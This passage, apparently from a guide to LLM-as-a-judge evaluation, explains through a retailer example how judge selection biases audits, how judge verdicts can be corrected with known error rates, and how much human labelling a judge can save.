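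Picking the best of several judge settings has the same effect, through the winner's curse, even if nobody looks at individual replies. Suppose the retailer tests 20 judge prompts on 300 replies each, and each prompt has a true error rate of 3%. If the errors are independent, the best-scoring prompt will have about four errors on average, an apparent error rate of 1.3%.

The retailer can still use an audit's results to tune the loop, but the audited sample then becomes part of the pilot, and the changed loop needs a new audit. The retailer therefore has to pay for new labels after every round of tuning.

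An LLM judge can help auditors choose which cases to check without invalidating the result. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026) describes audits of model updates in which people label only cases where the old and new versions disagree, and a judge can direct them to the suspicious ones. The guarantee holds if every disagreement keeps a minimum chance of selection and the software decides whether to request a label before anyone sees that label. Under these conditions, a bad judge wastes labels but the audit remains valid.

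### How much labelling a judge can save

A judge's verdicts on many outputs can also replace some human labels. If the judge accepts a share A of drafts, the correct share is (A − f)/(t − f). For the retailer's first drafts, this gives (0.76 − 0.2)/(0.9 − 0.2), or 80%. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) estimates t and f from a small labelled set and uses them to adjust a test of whether a model's failure rate is acceptable. The estimate of the correct share becomes unstable when t and f are close. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) simulated a judge that was right 60% of the time on both correct and wrong answers. Correcting with this formula gave intervals about ten times as wide as those from the best methods.

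Better methods average the judge's verdicts over many outputs, then correct that average by the mean difference between human labels and judge verdicts on a small sample. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that if the judge is no more accurate than the model under evaluation, no unbiased method can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half, however many verdicts the judge provides. In their experiments, larger reductions were rare and occurred only when a leading model judged much weaker ones.

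The number of human labels a judge saves depends on the correlation between its verdicts and those labels. With unlimited verdicts, the share of labels saved is the square of that correlation. A high agreement rate is no substitute for correlation, because a judge that agrees with people 90% of the time can still overestimate or underestimate the average by 10 percentage points.

The acceptance check's verdicts don't reduce the number of labels needed for the retailer's audit, because every reply the retailer sent got the same verdict. If a second judge had the same error rates as the first and made its mistakes independently, it would save about 43% of the labels on ordinary first drafts but only 24% on accepted replies. Staff would then need to read about 227 accepted replies instead of 300 for the same precision. The saving would be smaller if the two judges shared errors.
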